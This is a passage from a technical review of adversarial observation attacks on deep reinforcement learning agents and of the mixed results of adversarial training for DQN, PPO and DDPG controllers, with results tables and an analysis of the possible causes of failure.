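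With two actions, as in CartPole, the losses lead to the same direction. The probabilities add up to 1, so making the best action less likely is the same as making the worst one more likely. Yet in Pattanaik and colleagues' CartPole test, their attack did more damage than Huang and colleagues'. The advantage there must have come from the rest of the procedure, which works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of $J_w$ and scale it to length 1.
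2. Draw a number of random step lengths and move the observation along the gradient by each of them, in the direction that lowers $J_w$.
3. For each candidate, find the action the agent would choose, and look up the value of that action at the *true* observation.
4. Use the candidate that leads to the lowest value.

FGSM, by contrast, applies its perturbation without checking which action the agent will take. The check is useful because the worst action's value can rise a lot without becoming the highest. Pattanaik and colleagues call their attack "optimal", but they prove only that minimising $J_w$ maximises the worst action's softmax probability. The attack searches along a single line, so it may not find the minimum.

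Of four attacks tested on ordinary agents in CartPole and Mountain Car, the gradient attack with sampling did the most damage. A naive attack that tried random perturbations and kept the most harmful one came second. It did more damage than both FGSM and an attack that took repeated gradient steps and used the final result. CartPole has only four inputs and Mountain Car two, so a modest number of random tries covers the possibilities fairly well. Random search is unlikely to work this well on Atari frames, which have far more inputs.

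Pattanaik and colleagues also attacked a Q-learning agent that replaced the deep network with radial basis functions, which interpolate smoothly between fixed points. This agent lost less of its score than the double DQN. They suggested that deep networks built from piecewise linear units respond more abruptly to small changes.

Robots such as Hopper have continuous actions, so there is no list from which to pick the worst. For these tasks Pattanaik and colleagues used DDPG and followed the gradient of $Q(s, \pi(s))$ downwards, where $\pi(s)$ is the action the controller chooses. Zhang and colleagues found a mistake in this formula. As the attack changes $s$, it changes both the action and the situation in which $Q$ judges that action. It can therefore move towards a reading that would be bad news if it were true, such as one typical of a fall, even if the controller's response to that reading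 would do no harm in the robot's real position. The corrected attack keeps the true state $s^0$ fixed and searches for the false reading $\hat{s}$ that minimises

$$Q\left(s^0, \pi(\hat{s})\right)$$

Zhang and colleagues found this version more successful. The original's sampling step correctly evaluated each candidate's action at the true state, but it sampled along the wrong line.

### Gains across masses, lengths and engine power

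Pattanaik and colleagues took agents that were already trained on CartPole and Mountain Car (double DQN) and on Hopper and Half Cheetah (DDPG), and retrained them under attack at every step. The attack probably changed only the choice of action. On observations scaled to between 0 and 1, the perturbation had an overall length of 0.03 for Hopper and 0.05 for Half Cheetah. The ordinary and retrained agents received the same number of training steps, so extra training does not explain the gains.

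Pattanaik and colleagues did all the retraining under normal physics, then varied features such as the cart's mass and the pole's length. They measured the average return over 100 episodes per setting, with four random seeds. The retrained agents did better over a wide range of settings in all four tasks. The 2018 conference version includes the retraining results for Mountain Car and Hopper only.

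In Mountain Car, retraining helped when the engine was only just strong enough to reach the goal and a few wasted pushes decided the outcome. Otherwise, the engine was either much too weak for any agent to succeed or strong enough for any agent to do so. Retraining also raised the score under normal physics, which suggests that the original agent still had something to learn.

The experiments are reasonable evidence that deliberately causing mistakes during training can prepare a controller for unfamiliar physics. They are weaker evidence that the mistakes must come from a gradient-based attack, because Pattanaik and colleagues did not retrain any agents on random perturbations. Mandlekar and colleagues had done so and found that random perturbations brought much of the benefit.

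Pattanaik and colleagues explained their gains with an idea from robust control, which is to maximise the average return over the worst few per cent of conditions rather than over all of them. They suggested that the size of the attack determines how large this worst share is. They left deriving the link between false observations and changed physics to future work.

### PPO controllers trained under attack

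In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested whether training of this kind protects a controller from attacks on its observations. They trained PPO controllers for Hopper, Walker2d (a two-legged robot) and Humanoid, attacking 50% or 100% of training steps. They tested each controller against random noise and four stronger attacks. One used the value estimates from training. Another, *maximal action difference*, changed the controller's action probabilities as much as possible. *Robust Sarsa* learned a new action-value function for the finished controller and used it to find harmful observations. The last attack combined Robust Sarsa with maximal action difference. The table gives average scores over 50 episodes, with the lowest score under any of the five attacks.

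| Training | Hopper, clean | Hopper, attacked | Walker2d, clean | Walker2d, attacked | Humanoid, clean | Humanoid, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,168 | 734 | 4,620 | 914 | 5,271 | 884 |
| 50% of steps attacked | 174 | 42 | −11 | −11.6 | 234 | 98 |
| 100% of steps attacked | 6 | 4 | −113 | −114.5 | 141 | 113 |

At an attack rate of 50%, the Hopper controller's clean score was about 5% of the ordinary controller's, and the Walker2d controller's was below zero. The training had failed to produce working controllers. Their scores under attack are almost no use for measuring robustness, because an attack can do little further harm to a robot that already falls over at once.

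PPO estimates $V(s)$, the value of a situation, but not the value of each action, so the attack Zhang and colleagues used in training searched for the false reading $\hat{s}$ with the lowest $V(\hat{s})$. They acknowledged that $V(\hat{s})$ is the value of being in the false situation, and that the controller's response to it may be good in the true one. The original DDPG attack had the same flaw, but partly compensated for it with a sampling step that this attack lacked.

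In their own results, the attack was sometimes weak. It lowered the ordinary Walker2d controller's score only from 4,620 to 4,589, and the Humanoid controller scored slightly higher under attack than without it. The attack did serious damage only on Hopper, where it lowered the score to 1,799. The failures are therefore unlikely to be the result of an overwhelming attack.

The training schedule is a more plausible explanation for the failures. Mandlekar and colleagues had to introduce their perturbations gradually, even with a maximum rate of 10% for process noise. Zhang and colleagues gradually increased the perturbation budget over the first three quarters of training for their own method, but they describe no such schedule for the adversarially trained controllers. They also describe repeated runs only for ordinary PPO and their own method. Bad luck alone could explain one failed controller,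 but hardly all six.

### A retest without the collapse

The following year, Zhang and colleagues trained PPO controllers under a value-based attack again, and this time the controllers worked. They trained 21 controllers for each method and reported the one with median robustness. Their tests now included a learned adversary, a second agent trained to choose false readings that reduce the controller's reward as much as possible. They trained between 100 and 200 adversaries for each controller and used the result from the most damaging one.

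| Task | Ordinary PPO, clean | Ordinary PPO, attacked | Trained under attack, clean | Trained under attack, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 636 | 2,755 | 291 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 1,086 | 4,058 | 733 |
| Ant | 5,687 | −872 | 3,469 | −672 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | −660 | 5,241 | 447 |

On Hopper and Walker2d, training under attack now lowered the clean score by about a tenth, instead of nearly all of it. Training PPO on attacked observations therefore does not have to cause the collapse seen in 2020. Zhang and colleagues did not explain what had changed. When training against learned adversaries, they found that updating the controller on the true state instead of the perturbed one gave worse results. A difference of that kind might have contributed, but this is a guess.

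*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) provides another counterexample. It used attacks designed to raise either safety violations or reward to train a version of PPO that also has to limit violations. These controllers had the fewest violations under attack and kept high rewards in most tasks. They also did better than controllers trained on random noise, so the choice of attack mattered.

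A working controller can still lack robustness. Under the strongest attack in the 2021 tests, the retrained controllers did worse than ordinary ones on Hopper and Walker2d. They did better on Ant and HalfCheetah, but the Ant robot still ran backwards and HalfCheetah kept less than a tenth of its clean score.

The scores for the separate attacks suggest that the controllers had mostly learned to handle the attack they trained on. Under that attack, the retrained Hopper controller scored 2,681, almost as high as without an attack, while the ordinary one fell to 1,464. But retraining made the HalfCheetah and Ant controllers more sensitive to random noise, which lowered their scores by 44% and 32%, compared with 23% and 7% for the ordinary controllers.

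### DDPG under the same kind of test

The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues also reports results for DDPG, the algorithm Pattanaik and colleagues used for their robots. DDPG does estimate the value of each action, so these results avoid the problem with $V(\hat{s})$. Zhang and colleagues trained 11 controllers with each method and reported the one with the median score under attack.

The main table in their paper contains an error. For the controllers trained with 50% of steps under attack, it repeats the clean scores of the ordinary controllers on all five tasks, including the spread between episodes. The appendix gives different clean scores, which are used below. Scores on Reacher, in which a robot arm has to touch a target, are negative, and those closer to zero are better.

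| Task | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | 50%, clean | 50%, attacked | 100%, clean | 100%, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,487 | 142 | 1,522 | 31 | 1,082 | −52 |
| Hopper | 3,302 | 606 | 2,694 | 41 | 973 | 24 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 | 92 | 1,000 | 39 | 1,000 | 82 |
| Reacher | −4.37 | −27.87 | −5.20 | −25.81 | −5.71 | −27.44 |
| Walker2d | 1,870 | 790 | 1,818 | 837 | 462 | 302 |

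The error matters mainly for Hopper, where it hides an 18% loss in the clean score. On the other tasks, training at a 50% rate had little effect on the clean score, so DDPG did not collapse as PPO had. At 100%, the clean scores on Hopper and Walker2d fell by more than two thirds.

The retrained controllers showed no clear gain under attack at either rate. At 50%, scores rose slightly on Reacher and Walker2d, by much less than they varied between episodes, and fell on the other three tasks. These results don't contradict those of Pattanaik and colleagues, who measured performance under changed physics. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat that test, so their controllers might have coped well with a heavier robot.

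On Inverted Pendulum, training under attack created new weaknesses. The ordinary controller kept its perfect score of 1,000 under four of the five attacks and was defeated only by robust Sarsa. The controller trained at 50% kept a perfect score only under random noise. The value-based attack, the same general kind it had trained on, lowered its score to 703, and maximal action difference lowered it to 238.

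## Why the recipe for classifiers fits reinforcement learning badly

In the experiments, some agents lost much of their skill on clean observations while training under attack, and many of those that kept it gained little resistance to strong attacks. Classifiers mostly avoided both problems, but they have three advantages that agents lack. The correct label never changes, every attack targets the current weights, and a wrong answer doesn't affect which image comes next.

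Zhang and colleagues blamed the failures on applying a method from supervised learning without a theory to justify it, but that doesn't explain what goes wrong. There are five main possible causes, and they wouldn't all produce the same failure.

### The label comes from the network itself

FGSM and PGD use the action a DQN currently prefers, $a^*$, as the label to attack, and $a^*$ may be wrong.

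How much this matters depends on the training procedure. When attacked observations go into the replay buffer, the network still learns from rewards, so a wrong $a^*$ only wastes an attack. The separate loss of Zhang and colleagues also trains the network to choose $a^*$ under attack. The program recomputes $a^*$ at every update, so the same frame can be labeled "up" at one update and "down" at a later one.

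Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, offer a simple model of how a network comes to pick the wrong action. They treat each learned value as the true value plus a random error. The network chooses badly whenever the errors outweigh Δ, the true gap between the best action and the runner-up. For two actions with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ, the chance of this is

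$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function. If σ is 0.1, the label is wrong 24% of the time at a gap of 0.1, but only about once in 5,000 times at a gap of 0.5.

These figures also weaken the explanation, because they imply that the label is usually wrong only where the choice of action hardly matters. An agent that wins Pong 21 to 0 can't be making many serious mistakes, and several of the early experiments started from agents that already played about as well as they could. Wrong labels should do more harm to an agent that trains under attack from the beginning, since many of its early choices are bad. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by leaving out the penalty during the first 1.5 million steps.

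### The attack changes the target

A false target is the DQN's equivalent of a wrong label, but its effects spread further. Suppose an agent receives no reward and reaches a situation where going left is worth 2.0 and going right 1.5. An attack on the next observation changes these values to 1.4 and 1.7. With a discount factor of 0.99, the clean and attacked targets are

$$0.99 \times 2.0 = 1.98 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.99 \times 1.7 = 1.683$$

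The attack lowers the target by 0.297. If it hits half of all observations, the average target is too low by 0.1485.

When a classifier trains on a wrong label for one image, the labels of all the other images stay correct. In Q-learning, the value that has just become too low goes into the target for the step before. If the attack has the same effect at every step, the total error δ satisfies

$$\delta = -0.1485 + 0.99\,\delta$$

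which gives δ = −14.85, a hundred times the average error in a single target. With rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, true values can't go beyond ±100, so this is a large error. The attack has the same effect as a small false penalty at every step.

Chen and colleagues describe a similar loop in ordinary DQN training. When an action earns a reward, the update raises the value of that action, both at the current frame and at the next one, because consecutive frames look alike. The maximum in the target then tends to select that action, which raises the target again. If this happens every time the program replays the transition, the value approaches $r/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 for a single reward of 1 when $\gamma = 0.99$. In the Atari game Alien, they found that the agent had a pronounced bias towards repeating its last action. Repeating an action may also be good play, so this bias doesn't prove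 that the loop exists.

−14.85 is close to a worst case for this example. An attack can also raise the target, so errors at different steps may partly cancel. Even a large error does no harm if it is the same for every action, because the agent only compares values. But here the true values of the two actions differ by only 0.5, so their order can reverse if the errors differ by as little as 3% or 4%.

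Part of the reduction is justified, because the agent would go right on the attacked observation, and going right is really worth only 1.5. If 1.5 already allows for later attacks, the correct average target at an attack rate of one half is about 1.73, midway between 1.485 and 1.98. The false targets average 1.83. That is closer to 1.73 than the clean target of 1.98 is, but it is too low for an agent that will play on clean frames. This fits the poor clean play of Behzadan and Munir's agents after training at high attack rates.

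Longer returns would provide a test. A DQN can add up the actual rewards over ten steps before it uses an estimate. The same attack would then produce a total error of

$$-\frac{0.15 \times 0.99^{10}}{1 - 0.99^{10}} \approx -1.4$$

instead of −14.85. If retraining failed just as badly with ten-step returns, false targets would be an unlikely cause.

### The deadly triad

In a neural network, an error can also spread directly from one value to another, because all the values depend on the same weights. DQN combines these shared weights with bootstrapped targets and off-policy data. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call this combination the *deadly triad* because it can make value estimates grow without limit.

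Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain the danger with a standard example. Two situations share a single weight $w$. The first has an estimated value of $w$ and the second $2w$. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is zero. If the program trains only on the step from the first situation to the second, the target is $2\gamma w$ and the error is

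$$2\gamma w - w = (2\gamma - 1)\,w$$

With γ at 0.99, this is $0.98w$, so every update moves the weight further from zero. Raising the first value also raises the second, so the target moves away faster than the estimate approaches it. If each situation had its own table entry, the second value would stay fixed and the first would converge.

Retraining lets errors spread in more ways. A clean frame and its attacked version are almost the same input, so correcting the value estimate for one also shifts the estimate for the other. The attack also changes how often the agent trains on each situation.

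To see how often the triad causes trouble in practice, van Hasselt and colleagues ran 336 variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, three times each, for about 20 million frames per run. They counted the runs in which a value estimate went beyond 100, a limit that true values cannot exceed with clipped rewards and a discount factor of 0.99.

| What they changed | Algorithm | Share of runs with impossible values |
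|---|---|---|
| Return length, from 1 step to 10 | Q-learning without a target network | Fell from 94% to 21% |
| Network size, from small to larger | Q-learning without a target network | Rose from 53% to 67% |
| Prioritised replay, from none to heavy | Q-learning without a target network | Rose from 52% to 77% |
| Prioritised replay, from none to heavy | Double Q-learning with a target network | Rose from 2% to 23% |

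Value estimates often rose above a million and then fell back below 100, but none grew without limit. Agents with impossible value estimates tended to play badly, though some with estimates around 1,000 still played reasonably well, presumably because they ranked the actions roughly correctly.

Given these results, runaway value estimates probably do not explain why the adversarially trained DQN failed in 2020. Zhang and colleagues used double Q-learning, which produced impossible values in only about 10% of runs at every network size. The attack would have had to raise that rate sharply to ruin the agent in all four games. Recording the largest value estimate during retraining would be an easy way to settle the question.

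### Stored attacks go out of date

A DQN that stores attacked observations replays old attacks, which may no longer fool it. With the settings of van Hasselt and colleagues, the program draws 32 transitions every four steps from a buffer of one million, so it uses each transition about eight times. A transition drawn from a full buffer was stored 500,000 steps earlier on average, and the network has had 125,000 updates since.

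*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) provides some evidence that weaknesses move during training. It compared ordinary agents with agents trained using the separate loss of Zhang and colleagues. The latter were still sensitive to small changes, but in different parts of the screen, and their sensitivity varied more from one state to the next. A perturbation aimed at the old weak points would probably miss the new ones.

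However, perturbations designed for one network often work on others. In Behzadan and Munir's first study, more than 70% transferred to a second DQN. Two versions of the same network should have at least as much in common as those two DQNs, unless the training between versions specifically removed the old weakness.

Outdated attacks could explain why an agent gains no resistance, but not why it loses skill on clean frames. A perturbation that no longer fools the network is little more than faint noise. It should distort the target less, so outdated perturbations may even do less harm through false targets. No early experiment compared stored perturbations with fresh ones with everything else held the same.

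### A fooled agent collects different data

A classifier trains on the same images however badly it performs, but a fooled agent ends up in situations it would otherwise have avoided and misses others. Suppose reaching the later stages of a game takes 50 good decisions in a row, and attacks cause a mistake on 5% of decisions. The agent then reaches those stages in about 8% of its games ($0.95^{50}$). As new experience replaces the old in the replay buffer, the network gets less practice at the later stages and may forget how to play them.

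Attacks during training can disrupt an on-policy agent more, because it doesn't keep data from earlier successes. One of the PPO controllers that Zhang and colleagues trained under attack scored 6 on Hopper, so the robot must have fallen almost immediately. Nearly all its data would then have come from falls, which makes it hard to learn to hop. This could also explain why Mandlekar and colleagues had to introduce perturbations gradually.

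The code from the 2020 study may offer indirect evidence. If Zhang and colleagues trained their DQN baseline with the option in *train.py*, the attack affected only the agent's actions, and the stored observations and targets were clean. The baseline still lost between 14% and about half of its clean score. In that case, the loss could have come from worse data, but not from false targets or out-of-date perturbations.

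However, unusual data can also help an agent, as Pattanaik and colleagues' gains under altered physics suggest. An agent learns much more from an occasional mistake it recovers from than from one that ends the game.

A developer could isolate this cause by recording the games of an unattacked agent and training a second agent on attacked copies of the recordings. The situations would then be the same with and without the attack. None of the early retraining studies did this.

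### Retraining a network that has already learned

Changing data and targets may also damage a network's ability to learn. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) defines *loss of plasticity* by comparing a network already trained on other tasks with a fresh one. The older network has lost plasticity if it ends up worse after both receive the same training on a new task. Adversarial retraining usually starts with an older network, so this loss could make it less effective.

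In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effects of changing data from those of changing targets. They counted *dormant* neurons, units that have become practically inactive. In image classifiers with fixed labels, the number fell during training, but when they reshuffled the labels from time to time, it jumped at each reshuffle.

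They then trained DQNs on a fixed set of recorded games. The number of dormant neurons still rose, but it fell when they also replaced the bootstrapped targets with fixed random ones. They concluded that moving targets are the main source of dormant neurons and that changing data doesn't appear to be a major factor. This supports the false-target explanation over the one based on changed data, but only indirectly, since no one was attacking the observations. Dormant neurons are also only one possible sign of damage, and an agent could forget the later stages of a game without any of its neurons going dormant.

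Other researchers disagree about the role of targets. Klein and colleagues cite Elsayed and Mahmood, who argue that a network can in theory adapt to changed labels by adjusting only its last layer, but may have to relearn its internal features when the inputs change. Attacked observations could require both kinds of adjustment.

Another experiment by Sokar and colleagues resembles retraining more closely. They took a DQN with many dormant neurons and trained it to imitate a better agent. Its performance got worse over time, while a fresh network with the same training kept improving. If a converged Atari agent were in this condition, further training under attack would be a poor way to make it robust. But this DQN had received four times the usual number of updates per step, which produces more dormant neurons. Behzadan and Munir's agents recovered at attack rates of 0.2 and 0.4, so they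 could still learn.

More updates per step also unbalance the weights. Chen and colleagues divided the largest weight in each layer by the layer's 99th-percentile weight. This ratio grew during training, and grew faster when the program replayed its data more often. Klein and colleagues think heavy replay amplifies loss of plasticity but is not its main cause, since ordinary DQN variants also lose plasticity on some Atari games. DQN is typically more sensitive than PPO to changes in its environment, but PPO also gets worse as the changes increase.

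Instability also makes it harder to use larger networks, which helped classifiers withstand PGD training. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested PQN, a relative of DQN with no replay buffer or target network. On two Atari games, only shallow networks scored well. In deeper networks, the gradients almost vanished and the scores collapsed. Image classifiers of the same depths trained well on fixed labels, but the deeper ones failed when the labels kept changing.

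Creus Castanyer and colleagues largely solved the problem by adding connections that skip layers and switching to a different optimiser. The modified agent beat ordinary PQN on 90% of 57 Atari games. Simply making the DQN deeper in 2017 might have made matters worse, but a deeper network is a more realistic option now. It is unknown whether more depth would help with adversarial retraining, because these experiments did not involve attacks.

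### One observation, several possible states

If an attacker can make two situations that require different actions look identical, training cannot teach the agent to tell them apart from that observation alone. Zhang and colleagues studied this limit with a *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The state-adversarial version adds a set $B(s)$ of permitted observations for each state $s$, and an adversary $\nu$ that shows the agent one of them, $\nu(s)$. The agent chooses its action based on $\nu(s)$, while the environment continues from the true state $s$.

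For a fixed policy π and a fixed adversary, the values satisfy

$$\tilde{V}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \nu(s)) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\left[R(s, a, s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s')\right]$$

This is the usual Bellman equation except that the action depends on $\nu(s)$. Finding the worst adversary for a fixed agent is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which the adversary chooses the observations and gains whatever the agent loses. Finding the best agent is harder, because each change to the agent also changes its worst adversary.

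A three-state example shows the difficulty. The agent can stay or move on, from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 1. Moving on earns 1 point in state 1, and staying earns 1 point in states 2 and 3. Everything else earns nothing. The adversary can make any state look like any other. (The published list of transitions contains errors, but the values all fit these rules.) With a discount factor of 0.99, the values under the worst attack are as follows.

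| Policy | Starting in state 1 | Starting in state 2 | Starting in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move on in state 1, stay in states 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Stay or move on at random, with equal chances | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Without an attack, the first policy is optimal and earns 100 from every state. Under attack it earns nothing, because the adversary can always show it a state that triggers the wrong action. The other three policies don't depend on the observation, so the attack has no effect on them.

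Zhang and colleagues proved two theorems with this example. First, there can be a random policy that no deterministic policy matches or beats from every starting state. In an ordinary decision process, some deterministic policy always does at least as well as any random one from every state. Second, there may be no optimal policy. To earn 100 from states 2 and 3, the agent must stay no matter what it sees, but then it earns nothing from state 1, where the random policy earns 50. An ordinary DQN is deterministic apart from occasional exploration, so the first theorem applies to it directly.

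The theorems are weaker than they may sound. The second requires one policy to be best from every starting state. If all three starting states are equally likely, always staying earns 66.7 on average and the random policy earns 50, so the conflict between the two policies disappears. Both theorems also cover only agents that react to the current observation. An agent that remembers its rewards could solve the example almost perfectly. It stays once, and if it earns nothing, it knows it is in state 1, moves on and then stays forever. This earns 99 from state 1 and 100 from the other two, whatever the adversary shows. Zhang and colleagues suggested studying policies with memory in later work.

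They also proved a limit on how much an attack can cost. The loss is at most α times the largest change the attack can make to the agent's action probabilities, where

$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] \max |R|$$

With γ at 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, α is 19,802. No attack could lower the discounted return by more than 200, so the bound is informative only if the action probabilities change by less than about 1%. For a DQN, they change by either 0 or 100%. The theorem therefore gives a useful guarantee only if no permitted perturbation changes any action. This is a reason to penalise such changes, but the theorem can't be used to predict an agent's score if a few of them remain.

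### Ambiguity at a budget of 1/255

In the example, the adversary can replace any state with any other, but an attacker with a budget of 1/255 can change each pixel by at most one brightness step. Two Atari frames can therefore produce the same attacked observation only if they differ by at most two steps at every pixel. Moving the ball in Pong changes some pixels by much more than that, so the attacked frame still contains enough information to locate the ball.

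An agent trained by Zhang and colleagues confirms this for Pong. It scored a perfect 21, and they certified that no perturbation within the budget would have changed any of its actions during the test games. Ambiguity therefore can't explain why the adversarially trained DQN failed completely on Pong. Zhang and colleagues also certified every action in Freeway, although that agent scored 30 instead of the ordinary agent's 34. They certified 98.4% of actions in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner, but an uncertified action isn't necessarily vulnerable.

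In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who can only replace a state with another that has the same best action. They prove that the optimal policy for the game without attacks is also optimal under this attack, so an agent can be robust without scoring lower when there is no attack. This policy is deterministic and needs no memory. They also prove that a small perturbation can change the best action only near a state where two actions tie for best or where the values jump.

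Li and colleagues argue that such states are extremely rare, with a total volume of about $\varepsilon^d$ for a budget of ε and an observation of $d$ numbers. This holds if the exceptions are isolated points. But the states where two actions tie usually form a boundary between two regions, and the volume near a boundary shrinks only in proportion to ε. An agent may also spend much of its time near such a boundary. In CartPole, a balanced pole stays close to the boundary between pushing left and pushing right. Their conclusion may still hold in practice, because a wrong choice near a tie reduces the return only slightly. The main exception would be a state where the values jump, such as the last frame on which a paddle can still reach the ball.

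Robots can face much larger perturbations. Zhang and colleagues used a budget of 1.5 standard deviations for each reading in Reacher, so two arm positions that differ by three standard deviations could produce the same reading. Even their most robust controllers scored about −12 under attack and −5 without an attack. This ambiguity could explain some of the gap. It is less likely to explain lower scores under attack on Hopper and Walker2d, where the budgets were only 0.075 and 0.05.

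Ordinary DQN training produces fragile agents, which is surprising if the optimal policy is usually robust. Li and colleagues attribute the fragility to training that minimises an average error. For example, suppose an observation is a single number between 0 and 1, and the network chooses badly in 100 bands spaced 0.01 apart, each 0.0001 wide. The bands cover only 1% of the range, so the agent usually plays well. But every observation is within 0.005 of a band, so an attacker who can shift observations by that much can always cause a mistake.

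They prove that a small average error, or even a small average squared error, can leave almost every state vulnerable in this way. In the same decision process, a small *maximum* error leaves only a small share of states vulnerable. Minimising a classifier's average loss can also leave inputs vulnerable, so the theorem helps explain why agents need hardening, but not why hardening has worked less well for them than for classifiers.

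### What experiments have isolated

The replay buffer can't be the whole explanation. PPO doesn't have one, yet its controllers collapsed in the 2020 tests. Kos and Song's A3C agent also lacks one, but it recovered on Pong with every frame under attack. DDPG does use a replay buffer, and it kept most of its clean score in the 2020 tests when trained at a 50% attack rate. PQN, which has no buffer, can become unstable even without an attack.

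Experiments have isolated several sources of instability in ordinary deep reinforcement learning. Van Hasselt and colleagues varied the length of returns, the target network and prioritised replay separately, and Sokar and colleagues separated the effects of moving targets from those of changing data. Evidence about the sources of instability in agents under attack is much weaker.

| Proposed cause | Failure it would explain best | Status for agents trained under attack |
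|---|---|---|
| The label is the network's own choice | Little resistance | Conjecture, and probably minor for agents that already play well |
| False targets | Loss of clean skill | Plausible, but not isolated |
| Out-of-date perturbations | Little resistance | Conjecture |
| Different data | Loss of clean skill | Plausible, but not isolated |
| Several states behind one observation | A limit on possible resistance | Proved possible in a three-state example, and ruled out for the Pong agent at 1/255 |

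False targets most likely caused Behzadan and Munir's DQNs to lose their skill on clean observations at high attack rates, and Nakanishi and colleagues' success with true-state targets supports this. Different data better explains the 2020 DQN baseline if the released option produced it. For PPO, the most likely causes seem to be the abrupt start of the attack and the resulting lack of useful data, but the same group's working controllers from 2021 make a firm conclusion difficult.

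Methods that keep the targets clean tend to work better, but many of them also compute fresh perturbations at every update, so their success doesn't show which change mattered. One could separate the two effects by training DQNs on one game in four ways, combining clean or attacked targets with stored or fresh perturbations. Zhang and colleagues needed about 15 hours on one graphics card to train an ordinary DQN for 6 million frames, and about 40 hours with their penalty. At those speeds, training five agents in each of the four ways would take roughly 300 to 800 hours on hardware that was already old in 2020.

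## Training changes that made attacked frames useful

From 2019 onwards, several groups trained DQNs that kept most of their score under PGD attacks. Their methods still perturbed frames along a gradient, so attacked frames can be useful for training. The main change was what the network had to learn from them.

### A second network for the attacked frames

Fischer, Stalder and colleagues (2019), in *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split the agent into two networks with the same architecture. A Q-network learns the values, and a *student* plays the game. Their method, RS-DQN, repeats these steps:

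1. The student chooses an action, and the program stores the transition in the replay buffer.
2. The Q-network trains on a batch of stored transitions in the usual way, with a bootstrapped target.
3. For each observation $s$ in the batch, the program looks up the action the Q-network prefers on the clean frame.
4. It perturbs $s$ to make the student less likely to choose the action it currently prefers. This gives an attacked frame $s_d$.
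5. The student trains to choose the Q-network's action when it sees $s_d$.

The student's loss is

$$L_S = -\log p_S(a_Q \mid s_d), \qquad a_Q = \arg\max_a Q(s, a)$$

where $p_S$ is the softmax of the student's outputs. The defence never alters a bootstrapped target. Q-learning is off-policy, so the Q-network can learn from games the student plays. The student has an ordinary classification problem, except that its labels change as the Q-network improves.

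The split probably also helps when two actions are worth almost the same. A Q-network has to give them similar values, so a small perturbation can reverse their order. The student's outputs don't have to be accurate values, so it can learn a clear preference for one action.

Fischer and colleagues trained agents on five Atari games for 4 million frames, saved the version of each agent that scored best in validation games, and tested it over 15 more games. The attack was four-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.004.

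| Game | DQN, clean | DQN, attacked | Student, clean | Student, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.00 | 0.00 | 29.33 | 27.93 |
| BankHeist | 222.00 | 3.33 | 112.66 | 121.33 |
| Pong | 20.20 | −20.73 | 16.73 | 15.87 |
| Boxing | 95.87 | −2.80 | 93.27 | 70.33 |
| RoadRunner | 9,406.67 | 0.00 | 11,920.00 | 9,293.33 |

With 50 steps, the student still scored 16.80 on Pong and 28.13 on Freeway. The BankHeist and RoadRunner averages are much less certain, because an agent typically did well on one level and scored close to zero on the next.

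The student had trained against PGD with a single step that used the whole budget, which is the same attack as FGSM. Training on a weak attack can therefore produce an agent that also resists other attacks, at least at a budget of about one brightness step.

Fischer and colleagues did not test an adversarially trained Q-network, which would have been the most informative comparison. They instead cited earlier work for the claim that adversarial training badly damages a Q-network. They also gave no scores for a student trained only on clean frames. The results are good evidence that the whole method works, but they don't show how much each part contributes.

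In another version, the student trained on *intervals* instead of individual attacked frames. The program gives each pixel a range of permitted values and computes the range of outputs that could result. If the preferred action still scores highest in the worst case, no permitted perturbation can change the choice. Fischer and colleagues introduced this requirement gradually, from frame 500,000 to the end of training. On average, they could then prove that the student's choice would stay the same under changes of between 1.1 and 2.0 brightness steps, depending on the game, compared with at most 0.001 for the ordinary DQN. However, this training lowered the average clean score on Pong to 5.13.

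### A DQN trained under a reversed attack

Fischer and colleagues also trained both kinds of agent under an attack meant to ruin learning. The attack reversed the sign of FGSM to strengthen the agent's preference for the action it already favoured, so that training would look successful while the agent came to rely on the perturbation.

The ordinary DQN trained this way became harder to attack. On Freeway it scored 22.53 under four-step PGD, while a DQN trained on clean frames scored 0. The reversed attack supports the action the agent would have chosen anyway, so it should have changed very little if it had affected only the choice of action. The learning updates therefore probably used the perturbed frames as well.

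The Freeway result is less impressive than it looks. In this game a chicken has to cross a busy road, and an agent that keeps moving up whatever it sees will get across fairly often, so no attack on its observations could hurt it. The DQN's scores fit this explanation. It scored 21.73 without an attack and 23.07, 22.53 and 21.20 under one, four and 50 steps of PGD.

Pong is more informative because an agent that always moves the same way loses. The DQN scored 20.46 on clean frames, −5.80 under the one-step attack and −12.87 under the four-step attack. The one-step score is close to the roughly −5 that Behzadan and Munir's retrained agents reached under FGSM. Nobody has reported PGD scores for those agents, and this DQN may be the nearest substitute. Its scores suggest that part of their improvement would have survived a stronger attack, though the comparison is loose because the training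 perturbations were in the opposite direction.

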